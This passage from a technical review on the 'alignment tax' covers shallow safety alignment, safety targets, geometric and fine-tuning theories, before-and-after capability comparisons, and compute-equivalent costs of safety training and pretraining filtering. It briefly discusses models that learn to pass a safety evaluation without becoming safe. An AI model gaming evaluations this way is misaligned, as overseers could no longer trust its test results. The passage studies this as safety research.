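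Two later papers offer explanations for this pattern. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens produce a larger training signal because they influence all later predictions, so the parameters behind them receive larger updates. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a proof that, under its assumptions, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation mainly change the model's predictions for early tokens and leave those for later tokens close to the base model's.

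Other training methods also change the model's behavior at later tokens. Qi and colleagues trained on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which increased the divergence at later tokens and often made the models harder to attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces a staged version of preference training that suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as the standard version. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before it decides, and the divergence between the trained and untrained versions is spread over that assessment instead of the opening words. Shallow safety is thus a property of common training methods, and safety training may have changed two models by very different amounts even if they refuse plain requests at the same rate.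 A sweep that tests only plain requests could measure the tax of a refusal prefix and miss the tax of more robust safety.

### A safety target with caps

Testing behaviour directly avoids much of this ambiguity. Canale defines a safety target as an evaluation and a maximum violation rate, for example harmful replies to at most 5% of a fixed set of adversarial requests. A model that refuses everything would meet this target, so Canale also limits refusals on harmless prompts and loss of capability. Canale recommends training on different kinds of attack from those in the evaluation, because otherwise a good score may only mean that the model has learned to pass the test.

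In Canale's own studies, the target for text classifiers under attack was an attack success rate of at most 10%, with accuracy on ordinary inputs within 2 percentage points of its starting value. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view, the target was agreement on at most 55% of two-choice questions. A model that always chose "A" could meet that limit without learning anything, so the share of "A" answers also had to stay between 30% and 70%. A run counted as successful only if the model still met the target at the next checkpoint.

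The number of test prompts limits how closely models can be matched on safety. A measured violation rate of 5% on 330 prompts, the number Qi and colleagues used, has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so two models with that score could easily differ by a point or two in their true rates. With ten times as many prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points.

The cap on capability loss causes a problem when measuring the tax. Suppose the cap is 2 points and a small model would have to lose 5 to become safe enough. The model then counts as having missed the target, and its loss is left out of the comparison. If this happens mostly to small models, the tax will seem to depend less on size than it does. For an isoFLOP sweep, it is better to fix the violation and over-refusal rates for every model and record the capability loss, however large. If a model cannot meet the target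 at all, Canale's rule for training effort is to treat the largest amount tried as a lower limit on the effort needed.

### Three measures of burden

Canale defines the alignment burden as the amount of some resource that a model needs to reach its target, and proposes three ways to measure it.

| Measure | What the researcher records | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found | Distinct failures that a fixed attack procedure finds on a fixed budget | Strength of the attacks |
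| Effort to target | The least safety data or compute that meets the target | Training recipe |
| Capability cost | Capability lost on reaching the target, or the training compute that loss is worth | Choice of capability tests |

Effort to target, measured in compute, corresponds to the compute used in the safety phase in the earlier formula, K·N^a·D^b, and capability cost corresponds to the tax, τ. The number of failures found fits into neither formula until someone measures how much effort it takes to correct each one. Capability cost can be negative, so a researcher can't simply take its logarithm and fit a power law, as with the other two measures.

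The measures can change differently with model size. A larger model might need fewer safety examples and lose no capability, but use more compute because each example takes more compute to process. Canale's two studies measured only effort to target, so their exponents don't show how capability loss depends on model size.

### Young's geometry of the tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, derives the capability cost from a simplified picture of a model's internal workings. At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Young assumes that one direction in this d-dimensional space tracks safety and that other directions track capabilities. Safety training then shifts the representation, and the KL penalty limits the length of the shift to some value ℓ. If the safety direction and a capability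 direction meet at an angle θ, the largest safety gain S that goes with a capability change C is

S = C cos θ + sin θ √(ℓ² − C²).

At 90 degrees, the model can gain the full ℓ of safety without changing capability. At 120 degrees, gaining the full ℓ lowers capability by 0.5ℓ, and keeping capability unchanged limits the safety gain to 0.87ℓ.

With many capabilities, their directions together span a subspace. Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto that subspace:

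q = ‖P_C v‖²,

where v is the safety direction, with length one, and P_C projects onto the capability subspace. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is ℓ√(1−q). In the 120-degree example q is 0.25. It is also 0.25 at 60 degrees, where the full safety shift raises capability by 0.5ℓ. Squaring discards the sign, so q alone cannot distinguish a tax from a bonus. What it measures is how much safety a developer gives up by holding capability exactly where it was.

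Young then asks how q changes with the width of the model and arrives at

q ≈ q₀ + m′/d.

The irreducible part, q₀, comes from capabilities that inherently overlap with safety. Young's example is chemistry, where the same knowledge serves legitimate work and the synthesis of dangerous compounds. The other part comes from m′ capabilities that are unrelated to safety but share a limited space with it. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so 40 such capabilities would add about 1% to the tax rate at a width of 4,096 and 0.5% at 8,192. If the number of these capabilities grew in proportion to the width, this part would not shrink.

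This gives some theoretical support for a tax that falls with model size. At fixed depth, the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width d, so a tax proportional to 1/d would have g = 0.5 in the earlier formula. But converting q into an addition to the loss takes further assumptions. The theory also has no term for the amount of pretraining text, so it gives no estimate of h, the growth of the tax with longer training.

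The result depends on the strong assumptions that safety and capabilities correspond to straight directions, the shift is small, and unrelated features are arranged roughly at random. Young also averages over inputs, which leaves out deliberate attacks, and takes the safety direction as given. Young's main prediction about scale is that, as models in a family get wider, the tax rate should fall as 1/d for arithmetic and translation but level off above zero for chemistry and persuasive writing. Young proposes the experiment but does not run it. The paper shows that the geometry is consistent with several earlier findings, but Young explicitly declines to count them as evidence.

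### Bounds from fine-tuning theory

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which a developer fine-tunes a safety-trained model for a task and wants to keep it safe. The paper analyses two ways of keeping the model safe, which resemble the two definitions of the constraint.

In the first, the developer mixes in safety examples and gives their loss a weight λ. The resulting shortfall in capability is at most

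λ × Σ (frequency of prompt x in the safety data) × KL(safe replies to x ‖ task replies to x),

where the sum covers only prompts that occur in both datasets. If no prompt occurs in both, the bound is zero. If the safety data call for refusals where the task data call for answers, it can be large. A higher λ improves safety but loosens this bound on the capability shortfall.

The alternative is to keep the parameters within a distance ε of the safety-trained model. The safety loss can then rise by at most ε times a constant that describes how steeply the loss changes nearby. This method needs no safety data, but it restricts every change to the parameters, including harmless ones. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, it kept the safety loss low but left a larger capability shortfall than the mixed-data method.

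The tax is zero in Chen and colleagues' analysis when no prompts are shared, and in Young's when the directions are at right angles. Young's formula gives the exact frontier within its simplified model, whereas Chen and colleagues' bounds are only upper limits, so the true loss could be zero even when prompts overlap. For the mixed-data method, Chen and colleagues also assume that the model can represent all the desired replies. This assumption rules out competition for limited parameters, which is one way safety training might change the best split.

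Their experiments support the role of overlap. Fine-tuning on code, which had little in common with the alignment data, left the smallest capability shortfall, while fine-tuning on general instructions left a larger one. However, the alignment data were Orca, a general instruction set, so the tests measured how well the model kept its earlier fine-tuning, not whether it refused harmful requests. They also used only one model size, so they did not measure how N affects either shortfall.

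## Comparing capability with and without safety training

Once a researcher has fixed the safety target, they can estimate the alignment tax as the difference between a model's capability scores before and after safety training. Researchers have made such comparisons since 2021, and these provide direct evidence of how capability changes. However, many of the early comparisons covered training that taught helpfulness and safety together, and all of the comparisons provide only indirect evidence about the compute-optimal split.

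### The matched pair

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as

Φ(θ_before) − Φ(θ_after),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and Φ for the score on a fixed set of capability tests. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same difference for reasoning ability but counts any gain as zero tax.

The subtraction isolates the effect of safety training only if nothing else differs. Both scores must come from the same model, before and after the safety phase, with the same questions, answer format and sampling settings, and equal effort to draw out what each version can do. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, illustrates how misleading an unmatched comparison could be. Human graders gave DeepSeek V3 40.5% and its base version 2.7%, but the prompts and output limits differed between base and post-trained models,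 and the training in between covered much more than safety. Attributing the whole difference to safety training would imply a negative tax of 38 points.

The result also depends on which model the comparison starts from. Sun and colleagues' definition starts from the pretrained model, but their experiments start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. Starting from these models measures the capability lost to additional safety training, while starting from the base model measures the combined effect of everything the developer did after pretraining.

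Some safety measures don't change a model's weights, training text or loss. For example, a developer can use a separate classifier to block dangerous requests or to check replies before the user sees them. Sun and colleagues note that such measures slow the model down in use. The classifier may also block harmless requests, which would lower the product's overall score. But the model itself is unchanged, so comparing two products that differ only in their filters cannot reveal a training tax. A reader who finds scores for a model with and without "safeguards" needs to know whether those safeguards changed the weights.

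Testing both versions on the same questions makes small differences easier to detect. If b of n questions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the score falls by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. On a test of 1,000 questions, 40 new errors and 20 new correct answers lower the score by 2 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. If each version had answered a different set of 1,000 questions and scored around 70%, the standard error would be about 2 points, too large to distinguish the same drop from noise.

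### Few-shot prompts and fairness

A base model may respond to a question with more questions, so researchers put a few solved examples before the question, a method called few-shot prompting. The examples show the model what the task is and what an answer should look like. A safety-trained model can usually answer without examples, which is called zero-shot prompting, because the same training taught it to follow instructions.

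The choice of prompt can determine whether safety training appears to improve or reduce capability. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, the model they trained from it, on public benchmarks including SST, which tests whether a model can classify a snippet of text as positive or negative. With no examples in the prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 59.2% and the version after reinforcement learning scored 81.7%. With 15 examples, GPT-3 scored 84.2% and the trained version 79.4%, probably because GPT-3 could infer the task from the examples.

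Examples in the prompt can also help the safety-trained model more than the base model. On DROP, which asks questions that require some counting or comparison across a passage, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 12.3 points below GPT-3 without examples but only 1.9 points below with them. DROP scores an answer by its overlap with a short reference answer, so a correct answer in a full sentence loses points. The examples may have led InstructGPT to give shorter answers.

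Neither prompt is neutral. A scaling law should measure what each version can do, so the fairest comparison is probably between the best score each version gets from the same list of prompts and sampling settings. The researcher should choose each version's best prompt and sampling settings on separate questions, because otherwise luck inflates the scores.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did something close to this in a coding test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning makes a model's output less varied, so sampling settings that suit the trained version may put the base version at a disadvantage. They tried ten combinations of two settings that control randomness on their 52-billion-parameter models and kept the best result for each version. The trained model still solved more problems. But when they put a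 couple of code examples before the problem, the base code model did slightly better than the trained one, so a prompt could have produced all of the gain.

Some tasks may not allow a fair comparison. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an earlier Anthropic study, left unprompted base models out of its dialogue tests because they were unlikely to keep to a conversational format. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared the base and safety-trained models only on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's method for sampling written answers probably favoured a model that could follow instructions.

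### Early results, 2021 to 2023

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters with reinforcement learning from human feedback, with and without pretraining updates mixed in. These updates raise the probability the model assigns to ordinary text. The table shows the change in few-shot score relative to GPT-3, in points.

| Benchmark | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion | 175 billion, with pretraining updates |
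|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 | +0.2 |
| DROP | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 | −1.9 |
| French-to-English translation | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 | +2.9 |

Mixing in pretraining updates removed most of the performance loss. One weight for these updates worked well at all three model sizes, though the updates roughly doubled the training time. Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising the KL penalty to 100 times its default value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but this did not restore the DROP and SQuADv2 scores, and the reward fell sharply. Since the penalty applies to replies to the training prompts, it may do little to protect abilities that those prompts don't require.

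Without the pretraining updates, the largest model lost the most on all four of these benchmarks, even as a share of GPT-3's score. That would imply that g, the exponent for how fast the tax shrinks as models grow, is negative. But the 175-billion-parameter model showed no loss on SST or on RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another. Poorer tuning might also explain some of the largest model's extra loss. Ouyang and colleagues scanned a range of learning rates for the smaller models but tried only two for the largest because of the compute required.

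InstructGPT is weak evidence about safety. Bai and colleagues point out that it was not trained to be harmless, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that it usually follows instructions even if doing so could cause harm.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* tested a much milder intervention, a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The researchers compared scores with and without the prompt on models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two Python coding tests, it lowered the scores of smaller models but raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly, by a similar amount at every model size, and changes in formatting affected scores far more than the prompt did. None of the 14 conversations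 contained a refusal, and the researchers cautioned that stronger interventions might still reduce capability.

Bai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The 10-billion-parameter threshold in Canale's review comes from their experiments. Averaged over seven benchmarks, however, only zero-shot scores improved at 13 and 52 billion parameters, while few-shot scores stayed about the same. The zero-shot gain therefore probably came at least partly from the models' improved ability to identify what each question required.

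Bai and colleagues mention two further reasons to be careful with the size trend. They collected the human feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data may have suited large models better. Their multiple-choice format, which listed the possible answers in the prompt, also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. These problems, together with the opposite trend in much of the InstructGPT data, leave even the sign of g in doubt.

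In OpenAI's comparison for GPT-4, the average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams barely changed, from 73.7% for the base model to 74.0% for the version trained with human feedback. Scores on individual exams changed much more. The score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the score on the SAT writing section fell from 90.9% to 84.1%. Some of this is surely noise. Both GRE scores are consistent with an exam of 40 questions, and if it was that length, the ten-point gain is only four more correct answers.

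*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared many ways of reducing the loss of abilities from RLHF and found weight averaging particularly effective. Weight averaging sets each parameter to a value between those it had before and after RLHF. A refined version varies the mix between layers. The researchers tested these methods on OpenLLaMA-3B and checked the findings on Mistral-7B. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the abilities that declined included translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

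Averaging also undoes part of the safety training. When Sun and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after supervised fine-tuning on safety data, the drop on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, shrank from 10.2 points to 3.3. But the model kept only about half of its gain on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests. A comparison of remedies has to hold safety constant, or the method that did the least safety training will seem to preserve the most capability. In Young's geometric picture, averaging moves along a straight line below the curved frontier between safety and capability, so a better trade-off should be possible.

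### Separating safety from helpfulness

More recent experiments start from models that are already useful and train them only on safety data. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal, in which each example has a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, which has long reasoning. An automatic classifier judged the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

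| Model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at mathematics and science than it was before it learned to reason. SafeChain did less damage but removed only about half of the harmful answers. Part of DirectRefusal's damage may come from teaching the model to reason briefly about everything. Training a third version to reason just as briefly about harmless questions would separate the effect of short reasoning from that of refusal. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites some evidence against this explanation, a study in which safety data with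 shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model lost different amounts of capability. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15.2 points after training on DirectRefusal but only 1.0 after training on SafeChain. A related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain data, and Huang and colleagues suspect that examples resembling a model's own output do less harm. The safety gain from SafeChain was also small, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points on GPQA after training on SafeChain, but this loss should not be treated as a tradeoff for safety because the model became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

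Sun and colleagues found that safety training reduced some capabilities much more than others. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation. On StrongReject, a safety benchmark, Qwen rose from 44.8 to 95.5 and Llama from 56.6 to 99.9. Their MMLU scores, which mostly reflect knowledge, fell by only 1.4 and 2.1 points. Their scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell much further, from 64.3 to 51.9 for Qwen and from 67.3 to 43.3 for Llama.

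Their remedy changes the direction of each training step. Training moves the parameters along the gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Sun and colleagues also compute gradients on small sets of general data, with 100 to 200 examples each, and collect these directions in a matrix U whose columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. They then replace the safety gradient g by

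g − U(Uᵀg),

which removes the part of the step that would, to a first approximation, change the loss on the general data. They recompute U every few steps, because the relevant directions shift as the model changes.

With this method, Qwen scored 64.0 on IFEval, almost its original level, and 97.1 on StrongReject. Llama recovered to 57.7 on IFEval and scored 94.5 on StrongReject. However, Qwen's MMLU score was 70.6, below the 72.1 it got with ordinary safety training. Sun and colleagues also report an "average gain", but it combines safety and capability scores, so it does not measure the tax.

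*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a similar restriction to reinforcement learning. Suppose that the columns of a matrix K hold a layer's inputs when the model processes general text, and that safety training changes the layer's weights by Δ. The method allows only safety updates for which ΔK = 0, so the layer's outputs for those inputs stay the same. Young reports that the method lost less than 1% on most benchmarks and up to 2.67% on mathematics and coding. Much of the tax in ordinary safety training therefore seems avoidable, and a tax measured with one recipe may not apply to another.

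Sun and colleagues repeated their experiment on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The table shows how ordinary safety training, without their remedy, changed each model's IFEval score, and how well each model did on StrongReject afterwards.

| Size | IFEval, supervised fine-tuning | StrongReject | IFEval, preference optimisation | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −5.4 | 86.5 | −6.5 | 74.8 |
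| 3 billion | −3.3 | 69.2 | −2.2 | 59.8 |
| 7 billion | −7.0 | 90.5 | −1.1 | 63.6 |

Under preference optimisation, the capability loss shrinks as the model grows, but supervised fine-tuning shows no such trend. The models also ended up with very different levels of safety. Under supervised fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model lost the least on IFEval and was also the least safe, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost the most and was the safest. If the researchers had trained each model to the same StrongReject score, the order of the IFEval losses might have been different.

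### The case for a negative tax

Some researchers think that alignment can make a model more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post on an AI alignment forum, uses reinforcement learning from human feedback as its main example. Researchers developed the method to align models, and it makes them less toxic. It also makes them so much more useful that every leading company has adopted it, including some that the post describes as hardly caring about alignment. The post describes GPT-4 as far more useful and far more aligned than its base version.

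One commenter replied that the gains come from rewarding helpful answers. Human judges without specific criteria will probably reward both helpfulness and good conduct, so a model trained on their judgements improves at both. The commenter expected capability to stay the same or rise if the developer told the judges to ignore harmlessness. On this view, harmlessness training still lowers capability, but the larger gain from helpfulness training hides the loss. The post's writers answered that GPT-4 differs from its base version in far more than refusals. That is true, but it doesn't show that harmlessness training contributed to the improvement.

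The benchmark results fit the commenter's view better. GPT-4's exam average barely changed, and the large models of Bai and colleagues improved zero-shot but not few-shot, which suggests that training made existing abilities easier to use. Bai and colleagues also tested how harmlessness data affects the preference models that supply the reward. Giving that data ten times as much weight in training lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter preference model, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion parameters. These figures measure how well the preference models judge replies, not how well a language model writes them.

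The post's other main example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The writers say o1 improved at both reasoning and resisting attacks because its training rewarded each step of the reasoning. In a counterexample from Huang and colleagues, reasoning training raised Qwen-32B-Instruct's score on their tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it also raised the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. In Young's theory, improving a capability also improves safety only when the change in the model's representations points partly in the safety direction, which is not guaranteed.

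People also disagree about how to define the tax. Another commenter argued that a method that improves capability can still carry a tax if the developer could have achieved the same improvement with fewer resources in some other way. This definition suits a study of training compute. Suppose safety training raises a benchmark score by 1 point, and spending the same compute on helpfulness training would have raised it by 3. The model then scores 1 point higher than it did before safety training, but 2 points lower than it would have with helpfulness training.

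Comparing three versions of the same model would resolve most of the disagreement: the base model, one trained only to be helpful, and one trained to be helpful and harmless with the same total compute. The difference between the last two is the capability lost by training for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trained models of both kinds and found the helpful-only ones far easier to provoke into harmful replies. However, their main benchmark comparison is between the helpful and harmless models and the base models.

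### Model size and training text in these comparisons

Most of these comparisons don't systematically vary model size or the amount of pretraining text, so they cannot show whether the tax changes the best way to split compute between the two. OpenAI compared two versions of one model, and Huang and colleagues' three reasoning models all came from the same 32-billion-parameter model. Ouyang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues each tested three model sizes but didn't train every size to the same level of safety.

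*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* covers the widest range of model sizes. All its models were trained on 400 billion tokens, or about 8 tokens per parameter for the largest and about 31,000 for the smallest. The small models were therefore trained furthest past the compute-optimal ratio. Springer and colleagues found that models trained far past this ratio are easier to damage, so the small models may have lost capability because of their long training as well as their size.

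These models all trained on the same amount of text, so their scores can be used to estimate g but not h, the exponent for how fast the tax grows with longer pretraining. If the damage depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, h equals g, and an estimate based on g alone would miss half of g + h, the sum that affects the best split.

None of these studies trained the models needed for an isoFLOP comparison, which would pretrain models of different sizes with the same compute and then bring them all to the same safety target. Pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens takes about 3.1 × 10²² FLOPs. With that compute, the 52-billion-parameter model would train on only 100 billion tokens, and a 2.7-billion-parameter model would train on about 1.9 trillion.

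## Turning a capability loss into training compute

A loss of 2 points on one benchmark may be more serious than a loss of 12 on another, so a developer can't judge from the scores alone how much capability safety training has removed. The losses can be compared by converting each to a compute-equivalent cost, the extra pretraining compute needed to recover the lost capability. The experiments that come closest to measuring this changed pretraining itself, mostly by filtering out text on an unwanted subject. They provide direct evidence about those methods, but only indirect evidence about safety training after pretraining.

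### Reading the cost off a curve

The method comes from research on improvements in capability. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared techniques that make a finished model better, such as giving it a calculator or asking it to reason step by step. Because these techniques raise scores on different tests, they estimated how much extra training compute would have raised each score by the same amount, and called this the compute-equivalent gain. If a model with a technique does as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

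For a loss, the same procedure runs in the opposite direction:

1. Measure the scores of unrestricted models from one family, trained with different amounts of compute.
2. Fit a curve, P = f(C), that gives the score P for any compute C.
3. Bring one of these models to the safety target and test it again.
4. Find the compute at which the curve passes through the new score, and divide the model's actual compute by it.

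The compute multiplier for safety training is C/f⁻¹(P_safe), where C is the safety-trained model's training compute, P_safe is its score after safety training, and f⁻¹ gives the compute that an unrestricted model needs to reach that score. A multiplier of 1.6 means that the safety-trained model performs like an unrestricted model trained with 1/1.6, or 63%, as much compute.

This ratio measures how much compute the model has in effect lost. To win the capability back, the developer would have to pretrain a better model and then safety-train it too, so the compute needed depends on the curve for safety-trained models. If that curve is parallel to the one for unrestricted models when both are plotted against the logarithm of compute, the ratio for recovering the capability equals the ratio for losing it. But if unrestricted models gain 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute and safety-trained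 models gain only 8, a model that drops 2 points has in effect lost a factor of 1.6 in compute, while recovering those points takes a factor of 1.8. Davidson and colleagues point out the same ambiguity for gains.

### Slopes, floors and ceilings

Over a limited range, a benchmark score often rises by a roughly constant number of points, m, for each tenfold increase in compute. A loss of Δ points then costs

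10^(Δ/m)

times the compute. On a benchmark that rises 10 points per tenfold increase, a 2-point loss costs 10^0.2, or about 1.6 times the compute. Near the top of the scale, where the same benchmark might rise only 2 points per tenfold increase, the same loss costs ten times the compute. The model need not have lost any more knowledge in the second case. The curve is simply flatter there, so a small change in score corresponds to a large change in compute.

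A flat curve also makes the compute estimate more sensitive to noise in the measured loss. If the 2-point loss has a standard error of 0.8 points, as in the earlier example of 1,000 paired questions, the 95% interval for the compute multiplier runs from about 1.1 to 2.3 on the steep part of the curve and from about 1.6 to 60 on the flat part. Uncertainty in the slope would widen both intervals.

The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. If small models guess at random on a four-choice test, they score about 25% before and after safety training, so the test shows no loss however much they have forgotten.

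Some estimates from Davidson and colleagues show how badly the conversion can go wrong. For a model that Google had fine-tuned on mathematical text, with each final answer chosen by a vote among many, a straight-line fit gave a gain of 1.2 million on a hard mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausibly high. On another test, a model with 175 billion parameters scored lower than one with 52 billion, so the fitted curve sloped downwards and the estimate was meaningless.

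A researcher therefore needs several tasks on which the unrestricted models are still improving steadily, and should choose them before seeing the safety-trained scores. Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest estimate for each benchmark, but doing the same with capability losses would exaggerate the tax.

The measure must also allow for capability gains. If safety training raises the score by 2 points on the steep part of the curve, the ratio is 10^−0.2, or 0.63, and the model performs as if it had received 1.6 times its actual compute. In the estimates for InstructGPT, the gain was equivalent to more than 130 times the compute on a few language benchmarks, while many others showed no gain. On following instructions it was more than 3,900 times, although the training had optimised for human preference, the measure used. Averages should use the logarithm of the ratio, which is positive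 for a loss and negative for a gain. Ratios of 1.6 on one task and 0.63 on another then cancel out, whereas averaging the ratios themselves would wrongly show that safety training added about 11% to the compute needed.

### Choosing the models and the score

Davidson and colleagues specify that the unrestricted models should be compute-optimal, because the curve is meant to give the least compute needed for each score. Few published model families meet this condition. In Google's PaLM family, the largest model had too little training text for its size, so extra compute seemed less useful than it was. Using PaLM, Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step reasoning was worth more than nine times the compute on many benchmarks. Using a family that was probably closer to optimal, they estimated 1.2 to 2 times on seven of eight tests. Those tests also involved less mathematics, which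 probably explains part of the difference.

The error can go the other way when small models train far past the optimum. Llama 2's 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used ten times the compute. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, that increase would lower the loss by 0.100. With compute split optimally between model size and training data, a tenfold increase from the same starting loss would lower it by only 0.083. A curve through the Llama models would therefore be too steep, and using it would underestimate the compute that safety training adds.

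An isoFLOP sweep produces suitable models. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 of them at budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, 85 on each of three datasets. To predict benchmark accuracy, they took the best model at each budget, fitted its loss on the benchmark's answers as a function of compute, and then fitted accuracy as an S-shaped function of that loss. The S-shape accounts for the floor and ceiling in accuracy. Fitting loss first helps because loss changes smoothly even at scales where accuracy is still close to chance.

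How the researcher scores the answers affects how well the first fit works. On MMLU, Held and colleagues compared three formats.

| What the model scores | Variation explained by scale | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer only | 28% | 82.0% |
| Text of the answer, without listed options | 68% | 57.7% |
| Letter and text of each listed option | 61% | 81.3% |

The combined format kept nearly all the accuracy and most of the predictability. Safety training may change a model's confidence in its answers without changing the answers themselves, so a mapping from loss to accuracy fitted on base models may not hold for safety-trained models. Testing their accuracy directly would show whether it does.

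Suppose the loss of unrestricted models on some subject falls as C to the power −u. If safety training multiplies that loss by G, the cost is

G^(1/u).

In one of the series that Held and colleagues trained, the loss on science and engineering questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over a hundredfold increase in compute, and the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to a predicted 1.61. These figures imply that u is about 0.10 for the sciences and 0.15 for the humanities. Offsetting a 2% rise in loss would therefore take about 22% more compute in the sciences and 14% more in the humanities. Here u describes the total loss on one set of questions over a limited range, so it differs from the exponent for reducible loss used earlier.

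The same approach can test whether the cost grows with scale. Held and colleagues model the ratio between two losses as

G = γC^δ,

and fit γ and δ to models trained at different budgets. They mainly compared subjects and dialects, but a researcher could put safety-trained models on top of the ratio and unrestricted ones underneath. If δ is zero, the cost is the same at every budget. If δ is 0.01 and u is 0.1, the cost grows as C^0.1, or by 26% for each tenfold increase in compute. Their rule is to interpret the sign of δ only when it is statistically significant.

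Measuring the gap at only one compute budget can be misleading. For models trained on openly licensed text, loss was 29% worse on humanities questions than on science questions at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, but the two were within 5% of each other at 10²⁰.

### Removing a subject during pretraining

Rathi and Radford (2026) applied this kind of conversion to a safety method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They wanted to know whether filtering a model's pretraining text could keep it from learning a dangerous subject. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve everything else, including biology. They trained compute-optimal models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

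A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version of the method, called loss masking, the model reads the marked tokens but does not learn to predict them. In another, called removal, a placeholder also replaces each marked token, so the model never sees it. Both versions were compared with document filtering, which drops whole documents.

For each filtered model, they measured the loss on medical articles and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model used about 30 times that much compute with document filtering and more than 7,000 times with token removal. This slowdown grew with model size because the loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute in the filtered models. The result matches the rate reading of the hypothesis, but only for medicine.

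The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain. The size of a compute-optimal model grows as the square root of compute, so the figure implies that the largest filtered model did about as well on medicine as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million, so the estimate seems to depend on extending the curve below that size. Rathi and Radford also warn that measuring by loss favours masking, because masking acts directly on the loss. A model that has never learned to predict medical words may give them extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss by more than its lack of medical knowledge justifies. However, the largest filtered models also scored close to chance on medical exam questions, so filtering did reduce their medical ability.

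This slowdown is the purpose of the method, so it should not count as an alignment tax. If filtering means that a model needs 7,000 times as much compute to learn how to build a weapon, the developer has gained safety. The tax covers only capabilities that the developer wants to keep, so it would include any slowdown in learning history or programming.

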